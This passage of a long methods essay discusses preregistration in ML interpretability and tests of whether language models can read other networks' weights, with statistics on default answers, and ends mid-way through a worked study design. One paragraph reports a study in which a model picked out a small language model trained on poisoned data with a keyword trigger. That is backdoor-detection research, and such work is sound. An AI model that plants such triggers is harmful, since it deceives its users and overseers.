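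The timing of the dose was a possible excuse. The documents were spread evenly over training, so about a third of them arrived after the rule had already collapsed, around step 2,800. After reading the first results, but before running anything new, the researchers registered an amendment that moved the full dose into the first 2,400 steps and named the conclusion they would draw from each possible outcome. The rule still did not recover. In one seed, accuracy reached 100% while the documents were arriving and fell once they stopped. (The rule also appears early in training without any added documents, so this seed is weak evidence that they helped.)

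In the paper's abstract, the researchers present this failure as a main finding: the edit that destroys a rule cannot restore it. The ledger shows that they had predicted the opposite. A reader could easily conclude that they had predicted the asymmetry, because they also state in the abstract that they registered every prediction in advance.

The two edits are also less alike than the abstract suggests. To destroy the rule, the researchers changed the pronouns that followed the girls' names used in the test. To restore it, they inserted different names, so that a model could not pass by memorising the new sentences. The evidence about the tested names therefore stayed as poor as before. The models may have failed because they did not generalise from the inserted names to the tested ones, rather than because a lost rule is hard to recover. Inserting the tested names in new kinds of sentences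 would help to distinguish these explanations. Registration does not prevent this kind of problem, because a researcher can register an unequal comparison as easily as a fair one.

### The unscoreable dose

To remove the rule from TinyStories, the researchers replaced "she" with "he" after girls' names in 43.7%, 64.5% or 100% of cases. They predicted that replacing 64.5% would be enough to destroy the rule, and it was in all three seeds. But a registered check required four unrelated rules to survive the edit, and in two of the three seeds the models also failed both tests of choosing between "a" and "an". The edit might therefore have damaged the models more generally. The researchers recorded both predictions for the 64.5% dose as unscoreable, although both would otherwise have passed, which makes the check more credible than one that only excuses failures.

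They were less strict about a related prediction, that larger doses would weaken the model's preference for "she" more. It passed because all four points fell in the predicted order, but one of those points was the invalid dose. Four points would fall in that order by chance one time in 24, and the three points left without the invalid dose would do so one time in six.

Validity checks can also protect a hypothesis from being falsified. The falsifier for the timing experiment required a measure that was valid in only one of three seeds, so it could not have been triggered. The falsifier for the theory of the critical frequency was too lenient. Both of the theory's predictions failed, but triggering the falsifier required an almost complete reversal, in which the two rules with the least support survived and the two with the most were lost. By contrast, a single run was enough to trigger the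 falsifier for the mechanism. The researchers had predicted that every model trained on web text would end below 50% accuracy, and one ended at 77%. An untriggered falsifier is therefore good evidence for a hypothesis only if it could plausibly have been triggered if the hypothesis were wrong.

### Test sets opened once

A fixed analysis can still give a misleading result if the researcher has already tuned the network or the probe on the test data. A sealed test set prevents this because the researcher doesn't open it until everything else is final. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026), a preprint, reports three studies that combined registration with sealed test sets, using small networks trained on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow. Modgil wanted to know whether such networks organise their activations around physical quantities such as enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the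 fluid is swirling.

In the second and third studies, the loading program opened the test data only if the registration was committed and unmodified and the request came from the frozen evaluation script. Modgil also committed a hash of each network before opening the data. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so swapping in a better network later would have been detectable. The first study's test data had no such lock, only a rule that Modgil would use them once.

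| Study | Main registered requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does learning to predict the flow organise activations around fluid quantities? | Large gains over an untrained network on three of five quantities, including one for vortex structure | Three of five, without the vortex measure | Not supported |
| 2. Does a common training penalty make enstrophy less prominent? | A drop of at least 0.20 for both types of output | Drops of 0.338 and 0.149 | Partially supported |
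| 3. Can a network be built with separate controls for the flow's strength and shape? | Both controls in at least four of five seeds | Three of five | Partially supported |

In the first study, the result would have been "partially supported" without the compulsory vortex measure. But two control networks would also have met the main requirement under that looser rule. One had learned from invented, non-physical motion, and the other had never been shown motion. Modgil had added the compulsory measure before training so that gains on simpler quantities would not be mistaken for knowledge of the flow's structure.

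The second study's other main hypothesis also passed, but the drop of 0.149 was too small to pass. Modgil had trained new seeds for this test. On the same sealed data, the seeds used during exploration gave a drop of 0.262, which would have passed. The hypothesis had come from looking at those particular networks, so a sealed test set was not enough on its own. With only three seeds in each group, chance could also explain much of the difference between the two drops.

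In the third study, Modgil registered one main rule for finding the shape control and one secondary rule. Each worked in three of the five seeds, and between them they covered all five. Modgil reports the combined result but gives it no weight, because it allows every seed two attempts. For one of the successful seeds, a correction to the output might have affected the verdict. Modgil checked this on exploration data because the sealed sets had already been opened once.

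The finding in the title comes from outside the registered tests. In 21 earlier networks, Modgil fitted a direction in the activations that predicted the flow's shape, meaning the balance between large and small swirls, with a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99. Pushing the activations along that direction barely changed the network's output, so the shape could be read but not steered that way. Modgil labels this result exploratory, but the subtitle includes "Pre-Registered Tests", so someone who reads only the title and subtitle could think it was preregistered. The high correlation is also not evidence of learning, because it was 0.96 in an untrained network.

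### A registered test with an insensitive probe

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a preprint, tested whether a language model that chooses between two routes also represents the one it rejects. The model was Gemma-4-31B-it, which has about 31 billion weights. Each prompt described a small network of states, with rules for moving between them and rewards at the end, and the model answered A or B. A probe then used the activations from just before the answer to pick the second state on the rejected route from six candidates. The test items came in pairs with different rejected routes, and the probe had to be right on both items in a pair. Independent guessing would succeed on 1/36 of pairs, or 2.8%.

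The registered test required the probe to beat four baselines on a sealed set. The probe scored 2.0% on 293 pairs and beat only one baseline. A baseline that used simple features of the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. Sion recorded the hypothesis as not met.

In later analyses, which Sion labels exploratory, the probe could not reliably identify even states printed in the prompt next to the chosen action. Its failure on the rejected route is therefore little evidence about the model. A positive control in the registered plan would have exposed the problem before the sealed set was used.

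The development results had also been a warning, with the probe scoring 3.0% and the text baseline 15.6%. Sion argues that the freeze ruled out any change at that point. That reading was stricter than necessary, because the test data were still sealed and a dated amendment would have left the final test just as fair. Instead, Sion used up the sealed set on a probe that was almost certain to fail.

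An improved probe scored about 69% on development pairs, but a control scored 82% by identifying the state on the chosen route and then naming the only other possibility. Sion redesigned the task to block this shortcut. Within each pair, the chosen route now stayed the same while the correct answer switched between two candidates. This time the positive controls passed, and the probe scored 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing (p = 0.18). Sion stopped there because a new sealed test of about 600 groups of items would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect that small.

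For the redesigned task, Sion first planned to count the pairs in which both answers were right and compare the result with 25%, the chance level for two independent guesses. But the correct answers in each pair are opposite, so a probe that always gives opposite answers gets either both right or both wrong, and scores 50% without any information about the target. When Sion simulated such probes, the original rule produced a false discovery every time. Sion amended the rule before recording the model's activations, and false discoveries in simulation fell to about 2%. Any researcher can run a planned analysis on simulated data that contain no effect, and doing so before registration takes almost no effort.

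### What a dated registration proves

All three studies, like the maze study, kept their registrations in version control. In git, the identifier of each commit (a recorded change) depends partly on the commit before it, so changing a registered prediction later would alter the identifiers of that commit and every later one. But the researcher's own computer supplies the date, and a researcher can rewrite the entire history before publishing it. A public commit is better evidence if someone else, such as a hosting service, an archive or a colleague, recorded it at the time.

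An independent registry dates each record and keeps it outside the researcher's control. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, recommends registering on a platform such as OSF Registries, which holds more than 100,000 public registrations. A public registry also makes it easier to find studies that researchers registered but never reported.

A researcher can keep a plan secret by publishing only its hash, then release the text later so that readers can check it against the hash. But if the hash stays in a private repository until the results are out, readers have only the researcher's word for its date. The researcher could also have stored hashes of several contradictory predictions and revealed only the one that came true.

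Even the best timestamp proves only that a prediction was written by a certain date, not that the researcher hadn't already seen the results. This is a bigger problem for small machine-learning studies than for drug trials, where many people know when the first patient enrols. One training run in *Natural Ungrokking* took about half an hour on a single graphics processor, so a researcher could run the whole experiment in private and register the prediction the next day.

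Sealed test sets have the same weakness when the researcher controls access to them. Sion describes the seal in that study as a methodological safeguard that would not stop an administrator, and Modgil controlled the code that enforced the lock. In a small closed world, a simple improvement is to publish the hashes of the trained networks and the scoring program, then generate the test data from a random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a named future lottery draw. The test data then cannot have existed when the researcher settled on the networks and scoring program.

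### Is registration worth it when experiments are cheap?

Machine-learning researchers have tried several times to adopt preregistration. The NeurIPS workshops of 2020 and 2021 tried the most demanding form, in which reviewers judge a plan before anyone knows the results. Reviewers can then point out a missing positive control while there is still time to add it. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman and colleagues (2023) proposed a lighter template for studies that measure how well a model predicts. They designed it to address problems such as choices made after seeing the data and accidental reuse of test data.

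Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), who used language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments, doubted that registering such work makes sense. When an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, they argue in a passage quoted by Vaccaro, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". A registered plan is a serious commitment when expense limits how many variations a researcher can try, but if experiments are cheap, researchers can try everything first and sceptical readers can rerun the study themselves.

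Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. If trying another prompt or model takes almost no effort, researchers can search until something works and leave the search out of the published paper. Registration then limits this searching, as the effort of running each experiment once did. Vaccaro compares this with reviews that pool published studies. Reanalysing existing results also takes little effort, and researchers now widely endorse registering such reviews because the choice of studies and outcomes is so flexible.

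To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models are prone to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. The design crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the true answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 versions

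The results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could therefore have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or an effect in the opposite direction, each from a defensible version of the experiment. They could also have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robustness check.

This is good evidence that an unregistered result from one version is hard to trust. It is weaker evidence for registering a single version, which would give an unbiased answer to an arbitrarily narrow question. Vaccaro accepts this point and suggests registering the full set of versions and a rule for combining them. That is practical only because the runs need little compute, so Horton and colleagues are right that low compute requirements change good practice.

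Their point about rerunning studies is also partly right. Vaccaro replies that published code reproduces only the version the researcher kept, and that busy reviewers are unlikely to search for the others. This is true of prompts and analysis choices, but a rerun is a better test for lucky seeds than registration is. When Modgil used fresh seeds, a result that would have passed with the old ones failed, and a sceptical reader with the code could have found the same thing. New seeds cannot reveal that a researcher chose one unusual prompt out of fifty, however, because the effect may be repeatable with that prompt.

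### Pilots, selective registration and discovery

Researchers usually need pilot runs to find out whether a task is too easy or a network trains at all. Modgil ran about 70 before the first registration, and readers cannot reproduce them from the released files. A pilot becomes a problem when the researcher chooses a design because it gave the desired result, then registers it as if it were new. Researchers using Vaccaro's template therefore report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. They can also register in stages, with rules such as using harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

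Dishonest researchers can leave pilots out, or register several studies and publish only the successful ones. Vaccaro concedes that no template can stop someone from lying, but argues that a dated public record, together with raw outputs and code, makes lying riskier. For honest researchers, the main benefit of a written record is that it helps them remember what they discarded, such as fifteen earlier prompts. A complete ledger helps with selective reporting within a study, but to detect selection between studies, readers also need a public list of the researcher's other registrations.

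Another worry is that registration will discourage discovery, since many interesting findings about neural networks came from unplanned exploration. Vaccaro answers that researchers can still explore as long as they label the results and, where possible, confirm them in a new registered study. The three studies here support that answer to some extent. The failed restoration, the readable direction that could not be steered and the shortcut in Sion's first task were all unexpected or exploratory, and all were published. Modgil also spent more computing time exploring designs for the third study (about 18 hours) than confirming the chosen one (about 9). But these researchers chose to register, so their experience is little guide to what would happen if conferences made registration compulsory.

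## Language models that read network weights: how many classes carry the score

In the November 2026 blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and two colleagues at MIT reported that a language model can work out what another network has learned without running it. They printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra what each network did. Astra also repaired networks and wrote new ones, but only the weight-reading result is a claim about what networks have learned.

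Astra identified the game for all four networks that played simple arcade games, and the shape for all three networks that drew shapes. It was also right in both attempts at identifying the training language of each of three small language models: Python code, romaji (Japanese in Latin letters) and English. It failed only at picking out the sycophantic model (one that agrees with whatever the user suggests) from a pair, where it got none of four attempts right from the weights alone.

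In the preprint *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated these tests with Claude Opus 5.5. According to Kundu, most of the original tests had one to four attempts, and the post did not state how the team graded the answers. Kundu trained new networks, wrote each experiment's grading rules before its first call to Claude, and usually made three to five attempts per network. Some tests also included untrained networks and reordered copies of the trained ones.

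### Four Atari games

Kundu trained one network each on Breakout, Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Freeway. All four had 13,586 weights, took the game console's 128 bytes of memory as input and chose among the same 18 joystick actions. Their shape therefore revealed only that the game was from Atari. Claude received no list of candidates and could answer "untrained".

Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. Many patterns of answers could have produced that total, so Kundu had set a second condition. A game counted as read only if Claude named it in at least three of its five attempts and gave that name in at most five of the 15 attempts on the other games. Claude named Pong and Freeway correctly in all five attempts each and never gave either name for another game. It named Breakout correctly in four of five attempts and gave that name once for another game. It never recognised Ms. Pac-Man,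 so the score came from three of the four classes.

Claude's explanations suggest that the score depends on what Claude remembers as well as on its reading of the weights. For Pong and Breakout, it found the few memory bytes with unusually large weights and matched them to published maps, which it remembered, of what each byte stores. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found bytes with large weights but remembered no map that fitted them. For Freeway, it relied mainly on the large positive biases of every "up" action. Reordering the 128 inputs would help separate remembering from reading. Claude could still find the important inputs, but the remembered maps would no longer apply, so Pong and Breakout should become much harder and Freeway should not.

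### Fifteen answers of "English"

For the language test, Kundu removed the layers that connect each model to characters and gave Claude the 7.1 million weights in between. Claude could calculate with the weights in Python but could not run the model. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts, five on each of the three models.

This gives a score of 5 out of 15, which is what guessing among the three languages would give. But a study that tested only the English model would have reported five out of five. The simplest way to detect the problem is to subtract, for each class, the rate at which the answer appears when it is false:

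contribution = (rate of the answer on its own class) − (rate of the answer on the other classes)

For English this is 5/5 − 10/10 = 0. If a system's answers do not depend on the network, each answer should appear at the same rate in both cases, so the expected contribution of every class is zero, whichever answers the system favours. Medical statisticians use the same difference, called Youden's index, to rate diagnostic tests. The table gives this difference for three of Kundu's experiments, including two versions of one. The control-task rows include the reordered copies of each network.

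| Experiment | Answer | Rate when true | Rate when false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Breakout | 4/5 | 1/15 | 0.73 |
| Atari | Pong | 5/5 | 0/15 | 1.00 |
| Atari | Ms. Pac-Man | 0/5 | 0/15 | 0 |
| Atari | Freeway | 5/5 | 0/15 | 1.00 |
| Language | English | 5/5 | 10/10 | 0 |
| Language | Python | 0/5 | 0/10 | 0 |
| Language | Romaji | 0/5 | 0/10 | 0 |
| Control tasks, first design | LunarLander | 7/7 | 19/21 | 0.10 |
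| Control tasks, first design | MountainCar | 2/7 | 0/21 | 0.29 |
| Control tasks, second design | Acrobot | 4/7 | 0/21 | 0.57 |
| Control tasks, second design | MountainCar | 3/7 | 0/21 | 0.43 |

No class contributed to the language score, although Claude found a useful clue in the weights. It estimated that the Python model used about 75 to 100 distinct characters and the other two models 26 to 38, but it took every estimate as a sign of English.

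In the same 15 attempts, Claude also had to identify the copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current character and copy what followed it. Each model had one strong copying head, always in the last layer, and Claude's list included it every time. A list of all six heads in that layer would also have included it, so false answers matter here too. Claude named the English model's copying head in all five attempts on that model and in none of the ten on the others, so that head's contribution was 1.00. The contribution was at least 0.8 for the Python model's head and between 0.5 and 0.7 for the romaji model's. Claude was therefore reading something specific to each model, even though its answers about language were uninformative.

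### The padding error

The control-task networks had learned to balance a pole (CartPole), swing up a jointed arm (Acrobot), drive a weak car out of a valley (MountainCar) or land a spacecraft (LunarLander). These tasks have different numbers of inputs and actions, which would have revealed which task each network had learned, so Kundu padded every network to eight inputs and four actions.

That is the standard shape of LunarLander. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, usually because of the shape. It gave this answer in all 7 attempts with the LunarLander network and in 19 of the 21 with other networks. The contribution of 0.10 is no evidence that Claude read the weights, because two exceptions placed at random among the 28 attempts would both fall on other networks 56% of the time.

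In both exceptions, Claude correctly answered "MountainCar". Both would fall on that network by chance 5.6% of the time, which is only weak evidence, but Claude's reasoning makes it stronger. One input had weights as large as 17, while the others stayed below 0.8. Claude took that input to be the car's velocity, which never exceeds 0.07 and so needs large weights to have any effect.

Kundu then repeated the experiment with ten inputs and five actions. This shape also matched a known benchmark, a multi-agent game, and Claude gave that answer in 21 of 28 attempts. In the main attempts, excluding the reordered copies, the score fell slightly, from 7 out of 20 to 6 out of 20. The evidence still improved, because the new default answer was wrong for every network, whereas the default had produced five of the seven correct answers in the first design. In the second design, all the correct answers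 came from recognising Acrobot or MountainCar, and Claude never gave either name to the wrong network.

Claude mentioned padding or unused inputs in all seven of its correct responses to the second design (including one on a reordered copy) and in none of the 21 wrong ones. In one attempt on Acrobot, it reasoned that training never changes the weights of an unused input, counted six inputs whose weights had changed, and correctly identified the task. Claude did use the weights, but its inference depended on the number of inputs and showed little about the behaviour the network had learned.

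### The effective number of options

Someone who hears Claude say "Pong" may be impressed because there are at least 60 Atari games it could have named. But the strength of the evidence depends on how often Claude says "Pong" when the game is something else. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, discuss this mistake in connection with convincing but uninformative results from generative AI. They define the effective number of options as one divided by the probability of a convincing result when the thing claimed is absent. For a single answer, this becomes

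k = 1 / (rate at which the answer appears when it is false)

For "English", k = 1, so the answer carries no information. For "LunarLander", k = 21/19, or about 1.1. For "Breakout", k = 15.

The number k limits how much an answer can change the odds. By Bayes' rule, an answer multiplies the odds that it is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the answer is given when true divided by how often it is given when false. The rate when true cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed k. Before Claude answers, each of the four control tasks has a probability of 25%. An answer of "LunarLander" raises the probability of that task to only 27%, since 7 of Claude's 26 such answers were right, while "Breakout" raises the probability of that game from 25% to 80%.

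Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "phantom evidence" for the gap between the number of options an observer imagines (N) and the effective number (k), measured as log(N/k). An observer who counts 60 Atari games overstates the evidence from "Breakout" by a factor of about four. For "English", the factor equals the number of languages the observer has in mind.

Despite its name, k does not count the options a system chooses among. A perfect reader never gives a false answer, so its k would be infinite even with four games to choose from.

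Showing only the best attempt lowers k, just as picking the best of twenty probes makes its score weaker evidence. If each attempt has a 1/15 chance of producing a false "Breakout", at least one of five independent attempts will produce one about 29% of the time, so k falls from 15 to about 3.4. Counting every attempt, as Kundu did, avoids this.

### Pong and the uncertainty of zero

"Pong" appeared as a false answer in 0 of 15 attempts. A true rate of zero would make k infinite, but 15 attempts cannot show that the rate is zero. If it were 18%, 15 independent attempts would still produce no false "Pong" about 5% of the time, so the data are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any k above about 5.5. With k at 5.5, an answer of "Pong" would raise the probability of Pong from 25% to about 65%.

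Even this lower limit on k assumes that the 15 attempts were independent, but they involved only three other networks. If Claude always gave the same answer for the same network, the attempts would amount to three observations, and the limit would fall to about 1.6. The effective number of observations is probably between three and 15, since Claude gave several different answers for the Ms. Pac-Man network. Retraining the three networks with new seeds, or adding more games, would reduce the uncertainty much more than asking Claude about the same networks again.

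The overall result has the same weakness. If we count each network once, a reader guessing among the four games would get at least three right about 5% of the time. Claude had no list of games to guess from, so its chance of guessing that many was lower. The strongest evidence that Claude read the networks is the detail in its explanations, which Kundu checked against the weights. For Breakout, the bytes Claude singled out were almost exactly those with the largest weights.

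### Ten untrained networks, all identified

Kundu used ten untrained networks across the tests of Atari games, control tasks and drawn shapes, and Claude recognised all ten as untrained. Three of them were in the first control-task design, where Claude called almost every trained network LunarLander. The untrained control therefore worked as intended but did not reveal that Claude was giving a default answer for trained networks.

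Claude can decline to name a task when given a random network, whereas a probe always gives a score. Standard methods of drawing random weights leave obvious signs, such as biases of exactly zero or values within a known range. Claude mentioned these signs, and its answers show that it can tell trained networks from untrained ones. A control that uses untrained networks therefore can't detect a default answer that Claude gives only to trained ones.

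The language test had no untrained networks, but they probably would not have helped there either. The other trained networks exposed "English" and "LunarLander", because each class is a negative control for the rest. Another suitable control would be a prompt that describes a network's shape but withholds its weights. If Claude still answered "LunarLander", the researcher would know before the experiment that Claude could get the answer from the shape alone.

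Writing the rules in advance did not prevent the padding error either. Kundu acknowledges that the rules covered how to grade answers but not whether the networks were suitable. Each experiment also began with one pilot call, but a single answer cannot show that a model defaults to the same answer for different classes.

The rules set in advance also had flaws. In the test of drawn shapes, Claude described what three image-generating networks produced, and each description was scored by the first word that matched a shape. Claude described handwritten digits in all seven attempts on the circle network, but two of those answers counted as correct because they mentioned a "ring". Without those two, only two of the three classes, squares and triangles, contributed to the score. Each was the scored answer in 5 of the 7 attempts on the network that drew it and in none of the 14 attempts on the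 other networks.

Claude also drew its prediction of each network's output, and a program matched each drawing to the closest of the three shapes. All 15 drawings in the main attempts matched the correct shape, including some that looked like a "2" or a "3". The drawings probably did contain information about the shapes, because a program choosing among three shapes without being given the right one would be correct a third of the time by chance. Claude may have seen the circle and then interpreted it as a zero. Kundu dismisses the result because the program could not answer "none of these", which seems too harsh. But seven of the 15 matches were close calls, and there were only three networks.

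Claude did better than Astra at finding the sycophantic model, with six correct answers out of six from the weights alone. Kundu had randomly labelled the models in each pair X and Y, and Claude's correct answers included both letters, so it did not succeed by always choosing the same one. But there were only three pairs, and guessing would get all three right 12.5% of the time. Claude also had the table that links the models' activations to words, which Astra may not have had.

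### Reordering and rewiring hidden units

Kundu's other control was hidden-unit permutation, which reorders the units in a hidden layer. Reordering does not change what the network does, provided that each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, so a faithful reading should not change either. Claude named the game for 6 of 8 reordered Atari networks, about the same share as for the originals.

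This is weak evidence, because Claude's methods hardly depended on the order of the hidden units. It looked at the total size of the weights leaving each input and at the biases of the outputs, and reordering hidden units changes neither. The control also misses default answers, although it can detect a reader that has memorised where a particular weight should be. Reordering did not change the networks' misleading shape, so in the first control-task design Claude answered "LunarLander" in all eight attempts on reordered networks and was wrong in six.

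In the preprint *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, Kumar and Najan (2026) raise the more general objection that a language model might recognise a statistical "fingerprint", such as the typical size of the weights in networks that do a certain job, without working out what the network computes. Any edit that preserves the network's function leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model can pass whether it recognises the fingerprint or works out the computation.

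They therefore propose an edit that changes the function but preserves the statistics of each layer. Suppose two hidden units have activations of 3 and 1. Output A copies the first unit and output B copies the second, so A wins by 3 to 1. If the researcher swaps the two units' outgoing weights but leaves their incoming weights alone, A copies the second unit and B the first, and B wins. In matrix form, the last layer changes from

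f(x) = Wh(x) + b to f′(x) = WPh(x) + b

where h(x) is the hidden activations, W and b are the last layer's weights and biases, and P is the reordering. The last layer still contains the same numbers, so a reader that relies on layer statistics should still answer A. A reader that follows the calculation should answer B.

Kumar and Najan first asked a model labelled GPT-6.1 Sol to predict the outputs of 24 tiny networks. It scored 100% on the original, reordered and rewired versions, and 29.2% when they withheld the weights. But predictors based only on layer statistics did no better than guessing on these networks, so the perfect score could not show whether the model would rely on such statistics when they were informative.

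Kumar and Najan then built networks with a deliberate shortcut that gave the right answer 94.8% of the time without following the full calculation. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, gave the rewired network's answer on 90.6% of the inputs where rewiring changed the answer, and the old answer on 1.0%. In a registered replication with 24 new networks, the figures were 87.5% and zero. When they switched off the model's written reasoning, it scored 41.7% both with and without the weights, so it was probably not using them.

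This is good evidence that a reasoning model can calculate the outputs of a network with four inputs and eight hidden units. The rewiring results do not show that models use calculation to name the task a network has learned, which is a different problem. Kumar and Najan also found no set of ordinarily trained networks on which their control could distinguish the two explanations.

### Other attempts to replicate the reading result

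In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tested Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the game networks from the original post. Both models named the game in 12 of 12 attempts, but scored at chance when the researchers shuffled the weights within each layer. Kundu writes that the original post reported no controls, but Goworek and colleagues describe the shuffling as a control from that post.

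The perfect score is consistent with Claude's weaker result on Kundu's Atari networks, because the original networks were easier to read. Their inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid, and the prompt identified which inputs showed the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. A person can also see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze in a simple heat map of the first layer's weights. Kundu's networks received memory bytes, which have no such spatial layout.

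Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games to test whether Astra could read more than the layout. Astra recognised Whac-A-Mole in all three attempts but missed that the player has to hit the moles rather than step on them. In a game where an asteroid falls towards a spaceship, it described the movement well but named the game Frogger every time. It had also called the original Freeway network Frogger, so the reported score of four out of four seems to have counted "Frogger" as correct for Freeway, a similar game about crossing a road. Kundu was stricter and would have marked "Pac-Man" wrong for Ms. Pac-Man.

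Goworek and colleagues found clearer default answers in other models. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Freeway" for 19 of 20 game networks. If the 20 were spread evenly over the four games, 15 were trained on other games, and the model labelled at least 14 of those "Freeway", so k is at most 1.07. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for seven of eight shuffled networks, with a median confidence of 80%. Shuffling exposed this default because it destroys the pattern in the weights but keeps their values, so they do not look freshly initialised.

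Qwen3.8-27B named the right game in 50 of 132 attempts on real networks and 17 of 116 on shuffled ones, so it was getting some information from the weights. Goworek and colleagues compared each correct answer with the most common wrong answer for the same network. The correct answer led by 15 to 7 for Breakout and 14 to 6 for Pac-Man, but only by 12 to 11 for Freeway, and it trailed by 9 to 10 for Pong. This suggests that Breakout and Pac-Man contributed most to the score, but it isn't conclusive, because a model that often answers "Breakout" might do so just as often for the other games. The study was a three-day project, and language models wrote most of its code, which nobody has independently reviewed.

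Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra which of two small language models they had trained on poisoned data, which made the model write gibberish when given a keyword. Astra chose correctly in all ten attempts when the poisoned data was present throughout training, and in seven of ten when it was added afterwards. Guessing would get seven or more right 17% of the time. Astra never identified the keyword, so its ten correct choices do not show that it could predict what the poisoned model would do.

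*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found another default in Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed gave Claude the weights of small image classifiers and asked which dataset each was trained on. Claude correctly named CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, for networks trained on it. But it gave the same answer for all three networks trained on photographs of fast food, and for a CIFAR-10 network with shuffled weights. Among networks for colour photographs with ten classes, the answer therefore had a k of 1. Claude did distinguish some networks of this shape. It called networks trained on Japanese characters MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, so it had probably detected that the images were black-and-white characters.

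Ahmed also tested whether Claude could tell which output stood for which kind of object. In a CIFAR-10 network, four of the ten outputs are for vehicles and six are for animals, and Claude found these two groups in the weights. When Ahmed reordered the outputs, Claude still found the groups in their new positions, but it named the classes by their standard order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. It had read the grouping from the weights but recalled the names from memory. Ahmed ran this test only once, like most of the others, but repetition matters less here than it does for a score, because Claude gave the specific wrong names that memory of the standard order predicts.

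Network size may matter too. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Liu and Yang found that Astra reliably read networks with 353 weights but did worse with 3,457. Kumar and Najan found perfect scores in predicting the outputs of networks with up to 4,099 weights, although they could not confirm which model had answered. The two studies used different networks and tasks, so their results do not establish a size limit.

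*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) turned such tests into a benchmark with ten reading tasks, on which Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.928. The benchmark regenerates the networks with new seeds and reorders their hidden units, so a model cannot score well by remembering where particular weights are. This does not prevent a model from falling back on a default answer, as Kundu's reordered networks showed. The published averages don't show which wrong answers the models gave, and with one or two attempts per task there would be few wrong answers to count. A table of the answers given for each true class would show whether a score of 0.744 comes from many classes or from a few.

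## A worked design for a small study

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a small transformer, trained on walks through an eight-room building, encodes which room the walker is in. The rooms form a ring, with one door in each wall between neighbouring rooms. Each room's floor is a 4 × 4 grid of squares, four each of red, blue, green and yellow. At each step, a program moves the walker at random to a neighbouring square (clockwise, anticlockwise, inwards or outwards) and records the move and the colour of the new square. The transformer learns to predict each colour from the moves and colours so far, and is never given a room number.

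The rooms have the same shape, doors and number of squares of each colour, and differ only in how the colours are arranged, so a single move or colour gives almost no clue to the room. *Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs for End-to-End Cognitive Map Learning from Image Sequences* (2026) uses a similar test room with sixteen places, where each of four digits appears at four places. If the walker starts on a random square, it spends an eighth of its time in each room on average, so a probe that always predicts the same room scores 12.5%.

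Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, trained a four-layer transformer on 2,048 walks of 400 steps through a room with 300 squares and only four distinct observations. The researcher can copy this network, which has roughly two million weights. It predicted the next observation almost perfectly, but it could search for a route between two places only by trying random walks, and it could not detect when it had arrived. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence of a usable map.

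They also found that a version forced to compress its internal state could fail to distinguish places with identical neighbours. The researcher therefore redraws the colours until no two squares have both the same colour and the same surroundings.

### The registered plan

The researcher registers the plan before training any of the networks included in the analysis. "Gain" means a trained network's probe score minus the score of a control with the same seed.

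| Item | Registered choice |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The room is easier to read from trained networks than from untrained ones or ones trained on shuffled walks |
| Primary measure | Accuracy of a linear probe on layer 3, calculated for each room and averaged over the eight |
| Runs | Five seeds, each with a trained network, its untrained starting point and a shuffled-data network |
| Pass mark | Average gain of at least 0.10 over each control, one-sided p ≤ 0.05, and at least six contributing rooms |
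| Exclusions | The first 50 steps of each walk, steps through a doorway, and networks that have not learned the task |
| Refutation | The networks have learned the task, the probe has passed its positive control, and the 95% interval for the gain over either control lies wholly below 0.10 |

The researcher trains the probe on twelve squares in each room and tests it on the other four, because the network might have a separate code for each of the 128 squares. A linear probe trained on all of them could then sort them into almost any eight groups, whether or not the groups were rooms. It can place a square it wasn't trained on only if the network's codes for squares in the same room have something in common.

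The exclusions remove cases without a clear right answer. Early in a walk, the colours seen so far may fit several rooms, and a step through a doorway involves two rooms. If a network fails to learn the task, then before fitting any probe, the researcher replaces it with one trained from the next seed on a fixed list. The study stops after three failures.

Pilot runs with other seeds and another building determine which layer to use. They also have to show that the smallest detectable effect, calculated as in Leutenegger's study, is below 0.10. As a positive control, one pilot network is trained to output the room number directly from layer 3, and the probe has to recover the number.

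Missing the pass mark does not by itself refute the capability claim. If the average gain is 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14, the prediction has failed, but the true gain could still be 0.10. In unclear cases like this, *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), a protocol for judging small improvements, recommends claiming no significant improvement, which is a sensible default here.

### The order of the tests

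1. Check that the networks have learned the task.
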